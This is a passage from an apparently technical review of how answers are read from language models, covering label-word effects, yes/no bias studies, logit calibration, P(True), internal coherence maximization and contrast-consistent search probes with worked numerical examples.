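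Other results show that the models did not simply understand the labels as a person would. They learned more slowly with words such as "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no" until they had seen 256 examples, although both kinds of label should have worked about equally well. The labels could also matter more than the question. T0 learned faster from the irrelevant question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from a sensible question with "cat" and "dog". The models may have learned that "yes" tends to follow texts that agree with each other, whatever the question.

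Larger models can sometimes learn a new meaning for a label from the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google put 16 worked examples per class into the prompt. When they reversed every label in the examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversal. Smaller models largely kept to the original labels, and their accuracy stayed near its usual level.

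The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This hurt small models more than large ones, and the effect varied by task. On RTE, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. Instruction training made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. Without it, accuracy fell as low as 31% when all labels were reversed, whereas the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance.

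*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal labels, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed. Examples in the prompt evidently don't always override a word's ordinary meaning.

A contrast pair normally includes no worked examples, so if a researcher appended "foo" and "bar" without defining them, the model could not tell which was right. If the prompt defined them, they would be codes like "A" and "B". These experiments also measured only outputs, so they don't establish how much arbitrary labels would affect a probe on hidden states.

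### Valid and void, or yes and no

More recently, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared descriptive options with yes/no answers by asking five models about legal texts. The models were released between mid-2024 and January 2025, several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. In one version of a question, Braun asked what kind of clause a text was and told the model to answer "Valid" or "Void". In another, the question was "Is this clause valid?" and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No". If the wording made no difference, the model would say "No" exactly when it had said "Void".

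The table gives the share of answers for the second option, calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English items.

| Model | Both options named ("Void" or its equivalent) | Yes/no question ("No") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% |

All five models moved in the same direction in English but showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The yes/no version was sometimes more accurate and sometimes less, depending on which kind of error a model had made before.

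Braun attributes the shift to a bias towards the word "No", but the results from another of his questions cast doubt on this. When he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "No" meant valid. Llama-3.1-8B answered "No" 1,390 times, although it had chosen the equivalent option 2,915 times when the question named both options. The other four models also answered "No" less often than their earlier answers implied. The models may have had a stronger tendency to reject the only option mentioned than to answer "No".

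The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the label words, because the question changed too. "Valid or void?" mentions both possibilities, while "Is this clause valid?" mentions only one. Braun used only one wording for each version, and all the texts were legal documents. Still, a shift of up to 41 percentage points is a good reason to try more than one pair of label words before treating an output as the model's settled answer.

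### Whether a probe works with other label words

A probe that detects whether an answer is right should keep working when the answer words change. Burns and colleagues tested this by training CCS on each of their ten datasets and applying the probe to the other nine. For example, they applied a probe trained on "positive" and "negative" for film reviews to "yes" and "no" for implications and to "choice 1" and "choice 2" for news topics.

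On most datasets, these transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. CCS trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when transferred, slightly above the 71.2% it averaged when trained and tested on the same dataset. Training on film reviews or on DBpedia, which used numbered choices, gave similar results. A single probe trained on all ten datasets averaged 71.5%. A probe that had only learned to recognise the word "positive" could not have done this, so the results are good evidence that CCS finds something the label words have in common.

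However, the researchers made the test easier by normalizing each new dataset separately before applying a probe. They took the average hidden state of all prompts ending in the first label and subtracted it from each of those prompts' hidden states, then did the same for the second label. This removed the average effect of the new words. Normalizing this way requires a batch of questions with the new labels, though not their answers, so the results don't show that a probe would work on a single question with unfamiliar label words.

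The scoring was also generous. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set. A probe that gave high values to true answers about films and to false answers about implications would get full credit on both datasets, even though someone using it without labels would get every implication wrong.

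The label words also changed with the task, so a drop in accuracy could have come from the new words, the new subject or the harder questions. Even where accuracy stayed high, the probe might have been detecting some other property that right answers share across tasks, such as being the more predictable continuation. A cleaner test would keep the questions and template fixed, change only the label words, and reuse the averages and the choice of true group from the training data.

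### What a good pair of label words needs

The meaning of each answer word should be clear without a key. "Positive" and "negative" work for reviews, and "Yes" and "No" work for almost any question that states one claim. When the candidate answers differ from item to item, as with news topics, numbered choices are a reasonable compromise, as long as the prompt lists them in random order. Lettered options may work equally well if a researcher only wants the output of an instruction-trained model. For hidden states, the main reason to prefer descriptive labels is that codes require an extra lookup, but the experiments here don't measure how much that lookup hurts a probe's performance.

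The two words should also have about the same number of tokens and be about equally common. Otherwise one word has an advantage in probability unrelated to the question, as "Canada" had over "U.S. of A.". Webson and Pavlick found no consistent difference between common and less common arbitrary words, but they varied the frequency of whole pairs and didn't test a common word against a rare one. With many questions, a researcher can partly correct a mismatch by shifting the decision threshold when reading outputs, or by subtracting averages when reading hidden states. Neither correction is possible with a single question, so matching the words matters more then.

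Finally, CCS requires exactly one of the two answer words to be right for each question. "Hot" and "cold" would fail for a lukewarm drink, because neither is right, and "sports" and "business" would fail for an article about the sale of a football club, because both are arguably right. "Yes" and "No" are safer, but only if the question has a definite answer.

Without labelled examples, it is hard to know which of several plausible pairs works best. Schick and Schütze tried each of two patterns with two sets of label words, one based on "Yes" and "No" and the other on "Right" and "Wrong", for a task with three possible answers. Before any training, the four combinations averaged 39.1% accuracy and the best reached 43.8%, but they needed labelled data to identify the best one. They therefore kept all the combinations and pooled the predictions.

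## Comparing the probabilities of the answer words

Zero-shot scoring picks the label word with the higher logit and uses no worked examples. Its main weakness is that a model may be biased towards one of the words regardless of the question.

### When every question leans to "No"

Suppose a model gets six questions, and the answer to three of them is Yes. The logit for "Yes" is $\ell_+$, and the logit for "No" is $\ell_-$.

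| Question | Right answer | $\ell_+$ | $\ell_-$ | Margin $\ell_+ - \ell_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 2.1 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Is 22+59=81? | Yes | 1.4 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1.9 | 3.1 | −1.2 |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 0.8 | 2.9 | −2.1 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1.1 | 3.5 | −2.4 |
| Is the Moon a star? | No | 0.3 | 3.3 | −3.0 |

Every margin is negative, so zero-shot scoring answers "No" six times and gets three questions right. But the three questions with the answer Yes also have the three highest margins. The logits separate the two groups perfectly, and only the cut-off is in the wrong place. Calibration moves it. The new rule is to answer "Yes" if

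$$\ell_+ > \ell_- + \gamma$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary zero-shot scoring. With $\gamma = -1.65$, "Yes" wins whenever it has more than about 16% of the two words' combined probability, and the method gets all six questions right.

Burns and colleagues set $\gamma$ without using the correct answers, choosing the value that made half of the predictions positive and half negative. In the example, that puts $\gamma$ between the third and fourth margins, whose midpoint is −1.65.

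Moving the threshold raised average zero-shot accuracy across five models and ten datasets from 62.8% to 67.2%. All five models improved, by between 2.8 percentage points (GPT-J) and 7.7 (DeBERTa). CCS averaged 71.2%, so the change closed about half of the gap between raw zero-shot scoring and CCS. Two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, can't easily do zero-shot scoring without further training. Burns and colleagues first trained these two to judge whether one text implies another, then used the difference between their "entailment" and "contradiction" probabilities in place of a margin.

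Calibration can't fix a model whose margins are uninformative, because it doesn't change the order of the questions by margin. If "Are spiders insects?" had a higher margin than "Is Paris in France?", no value of $\gamma$ would make both answers correct.

### When the right answers are not balanced

The half-and-half rule assumes that about half of the right answers are Yes. Suppose the batch instead contains the question about cats, with a margin of −0.5, and five questions whose right answer is No, with margins of −1.8, −2.1, −2.4, −2.7 and −3.0. The rule now puts $\gamma$ between −2.1 and −2.4, so the model answers "Yes" three times. Two of those answers are wrong, which leaves four right out of six. Without calibration, the model would have answered "No" every time and got five right.

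More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the right answers is Yes and the rule answers "Yes" half the time, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \left|\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

If 90% of the right answers are No, the rule can't exceed 60% accuracy, while always answering "No" scores 90%.

Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the answers in every dataset, which requires knowing the labels. The balance is often unknown and can be extreme. Canavan and colleagues point out that someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and in one of their training sets 99% of the command sequences were safe. A half-and-half threshold would mark about half of that set as malicious. Unbalanced answers can also mislead probes. A researcher who knows the approximate share of Yes answers can set $\gamma$ to match it, but this still requires some information about the answers.

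### Estimating the bias from an empty question

The calibration in Burns and colleagues is a variant of an earlier method, which doesn't require a batch of questions. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured a model's bias toward particular answers by giving it an input with no content. The prompt for GPT-3 contained two labelled film reviews, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. An unbiased model would assign "Positive" and "Negative" a probability of 50% each, but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive".

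Zhao and colleagues then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and picked the label with the larger result. With two labels, this amounts to the threshold rule with

$$\gamma = \ell_+^{\text{empty}} - \ell_-^{\text{empty}}$$

For the film reviews, $\gamma$ is the logarithm of 0.618/0.382, or about 0.48. If an empty question in the invented example had logits of 1.0 for "Yes" and 2.7 for "No", $\gamma$ would be −1.7, and the rule would get every question right in both the balanced and the unbalanced batch. This method also works on a single question.

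Zhao and colleagues traced the bias to three sources. GPT-3 was more likely to predict labels that were frequent among the worked examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. Only the last source applies when the prompt has no examples. On DBPedia, where all 14 categories are equally frequent, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

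Without worked examples, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. Accuracy on film reviews rose less, from 71.6% to 75.8%, and accuracy on RTE, the textual entailment task, stayed at 57.8%. The large gains were on tasks with many label words, and those words differ more in how common they are, so these results may overstate the benefit for yes/no questions.

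The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 74.2% when it was "N/A". Averaging over "N/A", a mask token and an empty string gave 79.0%.

An input that seems empty may still favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match exactly, so the model tends to predict that one follows from the other. Yes/no questions could have a similar problem, since "No" may be a sensible reply to "Is N/A true?" The paper proposes estimating the bias from the average prediction over a batch of real inputs instead, but that average again depends on the mix of right answers in the batch.

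### Whether models prefer "Yes" or "No"

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is known as acquiescence bias. Braun looked for this bias in language models using the legal texts described in the previous section, which came from seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Besides the neutral choice between two named options and the plain yes/no question, Braun tried questions that began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree".

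The table shows how the number of answers for the second option changed when the neutral choice became a plain yes/no question, with "No" as the second option.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +190% | +132% | −29% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +203% | +220% | +27% |
| Gemma-2-27B | +144% | +12% | +536% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +31% | −3% | +81% |
| GPT-4o | +70% | −24% | +21% |

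In English, the number rose for every model, by between 31% and 203%. If models were as agreeable as people, it would have fallen. The "Do you agree" wording gave a similar result, with increases of 29% to 187%. The largest increase in the table is for Gemma in Polish, but it started from a low base. Gemma had chosen the second option for only 144 of 3,453 texts (4%), and "No" rose to 27%. Only the English results support a general preference for "No".

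A larger study found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 English prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at a party, then asks, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is Yes, but it becomes No if "true" is replaced with "false". The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could and read the first word of each answer.

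They measured a model's bias as its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "Yes" minus its accuracy on those whose right answer is "No". A model that always says "Yes" scores 1, and one that always says "No" scores −1.

| Model | Accuracy when Yes is right | Accuracy when No is right | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93.8% | 9.5% | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.8% | 21.8% | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 64.2% | +0.10 |
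| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 87.1% | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 81.6% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 79.9% | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23.3% | 89.5% | −0.66 |

Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "Yes" and 14 towards "No". Only nine scored above 50% on both kinds of question. Larger models tended to be less biased in three of the four families that came in several sizes. In Qwen3, the bias shrank from 0.84 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, larger ones tended to be more biased.

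For the strongest models, negated questions explain most of the apparent preference for "No". On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B got 97.7% right where the answer was Yes and 98.0% where it was No. Its bias came from questions such as "Is it false that ...?" Weaker models were biased even on questions without negation. Across all the models, scores on the worse kind of question (those with the answer Yes or those with the answer No) correlated at 0.90 with the same scores computed from questions without negation.

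Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It gave almost three times as many "No" answers when Braun changed the question format, but Hasan and colleagues measured a bias of only +0.03. The studies measure different things, since Braun compared two wordings while Hasan and colleagues compared accuracy on two kinds of question. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model's preference stays the same across tasks. A researcher should estimate $\gamma$ anew for each model and prompt template.

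Neither study tested whether moving the threshold would have recovered the right answers. A model that always writes "Yes" may still give "Yes" a higher margin when "Yes" is correct, as the smallest Qwen3 model did in the earlier comparison of access levels.

### Asking whether a proposed answer is true

Another way to use output probabilities is to show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question such as who was the first president of the United States. They then gave it the question again with the proposed answer, "George Washington was the first president", and asked whether this was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The proposed answer can be any length, because the model only has to score two short labels.

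For a yes/no question, a researcher can compute P(True) once for "Yes" and once for "No". The two results should add up to 1, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested whether these probabilities were calibrated in the statistical sense, which is different from moving a threshold. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a P(True) of 0.7 are right. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, their largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

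The models judged their own answers less accurately. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. One likely reason is that a model tends to write answers that it would also rate as plausible, so its own mistakes are the hardest for it to detect. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

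Training on human feedback made the probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by dividing the logits by 2.5. With two options, this moves both probabilities closer to 0.5 without changing which is higher, so it corrects overconfidence but not a bias toward "True".

P(True) is still a standard measure. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses it alongside a score from 0 to 100 that the model is asked to give and the agreement between repeated answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes it in tests on short factual questions and finds only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned ones. In the study of obscure facts described earlier, P(True) was the best of the scores based on output probabilities, but a probe did better.

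This method has done much worse on questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Gemini, the AUC was 0.507, compared with 0.812 when the model stated its confidence. One possible cause is that a model that misreads a table when answering misreads it the same way when checking the answer, but the paper's results don't establish this.

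Working through a problem doesn't always help a model judge its answer either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they answered. On logic problems, the average gap between Claude's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.341 to 0.472, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. This measure differs from P(True), but the result raises the same concern, that a model's finished reasoning may make it more confident in its answer even when the answer is wrong.

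### Labelling many questions together

The methods so far score each question separately, even if they use a batch to set the threshold. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), instead searches for a set of labels that fit together. It is based on the idea that if the labels follow one concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, the model should be able to predict each label from all the others.

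For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\})$$

To compute each term, the researcher puts the other labelled questions in the prompt as worked examples and reads the probability of label $y_i$. This alone isn't enough, because labelling everything "True" would also make each label easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a count of logical contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

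$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is usually between 20 and 50. The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparison between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Logically, only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them rate either honesty and hacking or lying and correct code as more harmless, and their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two are coherent. One rates honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the other rates lying and hacking as more harmless. The first of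 these scores higher because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore use the meaning of the words to identify which group of answers is true, whereas CCS leaves this open.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long for thousands of questions, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick a question, which may be new or already labelled. Unlabelled questions that have a logical connection to labelled ones come up more often.
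3. Show the model the other labelled questions and assign the label it finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and keep the combination with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score and $T$ starts at 10 and falls over time.

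Step 4 is necessary because contradictions have little weight in the score. With four labels and $\alpha = 50$, the first term of $U$ is about −21 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and about −139 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. One contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2 points. The last step lets the search accept some changes that lower the score early on, so it doesn't get stuck with its first guesses. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could revisit them.

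The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new questions. They used Llama models trained only to predict text, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks. The table compares ICM with CCS and with the same training on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
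| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The outside labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA came with the benchmarks. For Alpaca, they were single judgements by crowdworkers, which are noisier than the majority votes used for testing. Zero-shot accuracy for the same Llama models was about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca.

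ICM also did well on a task that people do poorly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. It reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for training on the true labels and 60% for human annotators.

The comparison with CCS isn't entirely even, because the ICM figures come from training the model further, while CCS fits a small probe and leaves the model unchanged. But Wen and colleagues favoured CCS by using its best layer and the better of its two possible assignments of true and false. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to finding a model's own answer. Common misconceptions also form a coherent set, so ICM could have labelled the answers by what people tend to believe, but it mostly found the true ones. The benchmark may have been in Llama's training data. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but they couldn't inspect the data.

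Models shown ICM's labels also did substantially better than models shown true labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. This suggests that ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task and are not just random.

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is simpler than ICM. The model labels the questions, and its labels become worked examples for the next round. Canavan and colleagues report that the final labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce. However, none of the methods they tested performed reliably when they made the data more realistic.

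Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's judgment of a poem's quality did not depend on whether it mentioned the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, gives a matching condition: they work when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. The model was not a good approximation for the sun poems. Wen and colleagues could detect the failure because they had the right labels. A researcher without those labels might get a coherent set that followed some other idea of quality, and couldn't tell from its high score that anything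 was wrong.

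## Finding the answer in hidden states without labels

Contrast-consistent search first removes the average effect of the appended words from a batch of contrast pairs. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two halves of each pair opposite values. The probe can also answer new questions.

### Removing the effect of the appended word

Suppose a hidden state consisted of only two numbers. The first is 5 if the appended word is "Yes" and 1 if it is "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. Two questions, each used once with "Yes" and once with "No", give four hidden states.

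| Prompt | Hidden state | Average for that word | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Mean normalization subtracts the average hidden state of all "Yes" prompts, $\mu^+$, from each "Yes" prompt, and likewise for "No":

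$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Each word in the table is right once and wrong once, so the truth values cancel out in the averages. Subtracting the averages therefore makes the first number zero everywhere and leaves the second unchanged.

Without mean normalization, a useless probe could meet all the conditions CCS imposes. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly confident, and its two values would add up to 1, but it would answer "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that mean normalization is important for CCS to work at all. They also rescaled the hidden states, which they considered less essential, and computed the averages separately for each prompt template.

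The subtraction works less well when one word is right more often than the other. With three questions whose answer is Yes and one whose answer is No, the average truth value is 0.5 for the "Yes" prompts and −0.5 for the "No" prompts. After subtraction, the first three questions have values of 0.5 and −0.5, and the fourth has −1.5 and 1.5. The signs are still correct, but the values for most of the questions are closer to zero, so a little noise can flip their signs. If the answer to every question is Yes, all the values become zero and the information about truth is lost.

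### The probe and its two losses

CCS applies the linear probe described earlier to the normalized hidden state and treats the result as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

CCS has no labels to set $\theta$ and $b$, so it relies on two properties that such probabilities should have. It measures violations of each property with a loss, a number that training is meant to make small.

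The first property is that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right, so $p(x^+)$ should equal $1 - p(x^-)$. The consistency loss is the squared difference between the two:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the difference is 0.9 − (1 − 0.2) = 0.1 and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

However, a probe that gives 0.5 to every text also satisfies this condition, because 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5. Setting $\theta$ and $b$ to zero produces exactly this probe, with a consistency loss of zero on every pair and no information about any question. CCS therefore adds a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

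$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

For the pair about cats this is 0.2², or 0.04, which brings the total to 0.05. A value of 0.5 for both halves gives a total of 0.25. The confidence loss can't work alone either, because a probe that gives 0 to every text would bring it to zero. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( L_{\text{consistency}}^{(i)} + L_{\text{confidence}}^{(i)} \right)$$

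After training, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is Yes, $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. CCS takes their average:

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$$

For the question about cats, this is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. That is above 0.5, so the answer is Yes, assuming high values stand for truth. The 0.85 isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that this answer is right, and Burns and colleagues left calibrating these probabilities to future work.

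| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, calling both halves true gives twice the loss of calling both false, because the confidence loss depends only on the lower probability. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ before squaring. With that version, both mistakes give a loss of 1.

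### Fitting the probe

In the two-number example, every true text has the normalized hidden state (0, 1) and every false one has (0, −1). Let $b$ be zero and let $k$ be the weight that $\theta$ puts on the second number. The true half of each pair gets $\sigma(k)$ and the false half gets $\sigma(-k)$. These add up to 1 whatever $k$ is, so the consistency loss is always zero. The confidence loss falls from 0.25 at $k = 0$ to 0.072 at $k = 1$ and 0.002 at $k = 3$, so training moves $k$ away from zero.

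Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance which combination of them represents truth. Burns and colleagues started from a random $\theta$ and adjusted it in many small steps that each lowered the loss a little. They did this ten times, for 1,000 rounds each, and kept the run with the lowest final loss, which doesn't require labels. Training is fast because it changes only the probe.

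The accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on its random start. Schouten and Bloem trained it on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the answer word, using 30 different starts. On SNLI, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, while on product reviews all 30 runs reached 94%. Keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy.

A low training loss also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new questions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), a replication on two of the original models, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss on new questions above 0.20, the lowest loss that a constant guess can achieve. They often gave both halves of a pair a value near 1, or both a value near 0. The histogram near the start of the 2022 paper, in which the predictions form two clean groups near 0 and 1, shows the training questions.

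The probes were still mostly right about the answers, and the formula for the prediction explains how this is possible. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to the "Yes" half and 0.8 to the "No" half. The loss is 1.20, six times that of the constant guess, but the prediction is 0.575 and the answer is Yes. In general,

$$\tilde{p}(q) > \tfrac{1}{2} \iff p(x^+) > p(x^-) \iff \theta^{\top}\left[\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right] > 0$$

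So CCS picks the half with the higher value. The constant $b$ doesn't affect the choice, and neither does anything that raises or lowers both values equally. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the individual values behave like probabilities of truth. This matters if someone wants to use the probe on single statements, where there is no second half to compare.

### Which group is the true one

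In the two-number example, $k = -3$ gives exactly the same loss as $k = 3$, because both parts of the loss stay the same when the two values in a pair are swapped. With $k = 3$, true texts get about 0.95 and false ones about 0.05, and with $k = -3$ it is the other way round. If the pair about cats got 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss would still be 0.05, but the prediction would be 0.15. CCS therefore has a sign ambiguity. The probe divides the answers into two groups, and the random start may determine which group gets the high values.

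Because Burns and colleagues credited each probe with the better assignment on each test set, a probe with 30% accuracy counts as one with 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels. Random answers gain little from this rule and would average about 52% on 400 questions. A direction that happens to correlate with truth gains more, because it gets credit whichever way it points. Even untrained probes averaged about 75% on some easy datasets.

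In practice, someone using CCS could determine the sign with a few labelled questions. If a probe divides the questions with 90% accuracy, the majority result on three labelled questions gives the right sign about 97% of the time. At 62% accuracy, three questions give the right sign only 68% of the time, and it takes about 45 to reach 95%. These figures assume that the labelled questions resemble the rest. If people can label only easy questions, the sign might be wrong for the hard ones.

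Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to determine the sign without labels, by joining statements with "and" or "or". Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22+59=237" in the other. Whichever group is the true one, exactly one of the two statements is true. The combined statement "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must then be false, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. "Cats are mammals or 22+59=237" must be true and should land in the other group. A researcher could take a majority vote over many such combinations. If the "and" and "or" statements land in the same group, something has gone wrong.

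The proposal works only if the model represents truth along the same direction in compound statements as in simple ones. *ccs on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations, in which probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, and vice versa. Llama 3 70B showed more transfer, though only some. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised, but most researchers still use labels to choose the sign.

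### The direction along which pairs differ most

Since CCS classifies each question by the difference between its two hidden states, a researcher could skip the losses and study the differences directly. Burns and colleagues call this contrastive representation clustering and tried two versions of it. The simpler one computes

$$c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$$

for every pair and finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, known as their top principal component. It then puts the questions with positive values along that direction in one group and those with negative values in the other. In the two-number example, the differences are (0, 2) for the question about cats and (0, −2) for the sum, so all the variation is along the truth coordinate.

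This may look like luck, because the calculation never mentions consistency. EleutherAI showed that it includes a form of consistency anyway. Let $A$ be the value of the first half of a pair along some direction, and $B$ that of the second half. Then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is positive when $A$ and $B$ rise and fall together, and negative when one rises as the other falls. A property that both halves share, such as the topic of the question, makes $A$ and $B$ equal, so the three terms cancel to zero. A property that is always opposite in the two halves makes the covariance negative, which increases the total. In the example, $A$ is 1 and then −1, while $B$ is −1 and then 1. Each variance is 1 and the covariance is −1, so the difference has a variance of 4.

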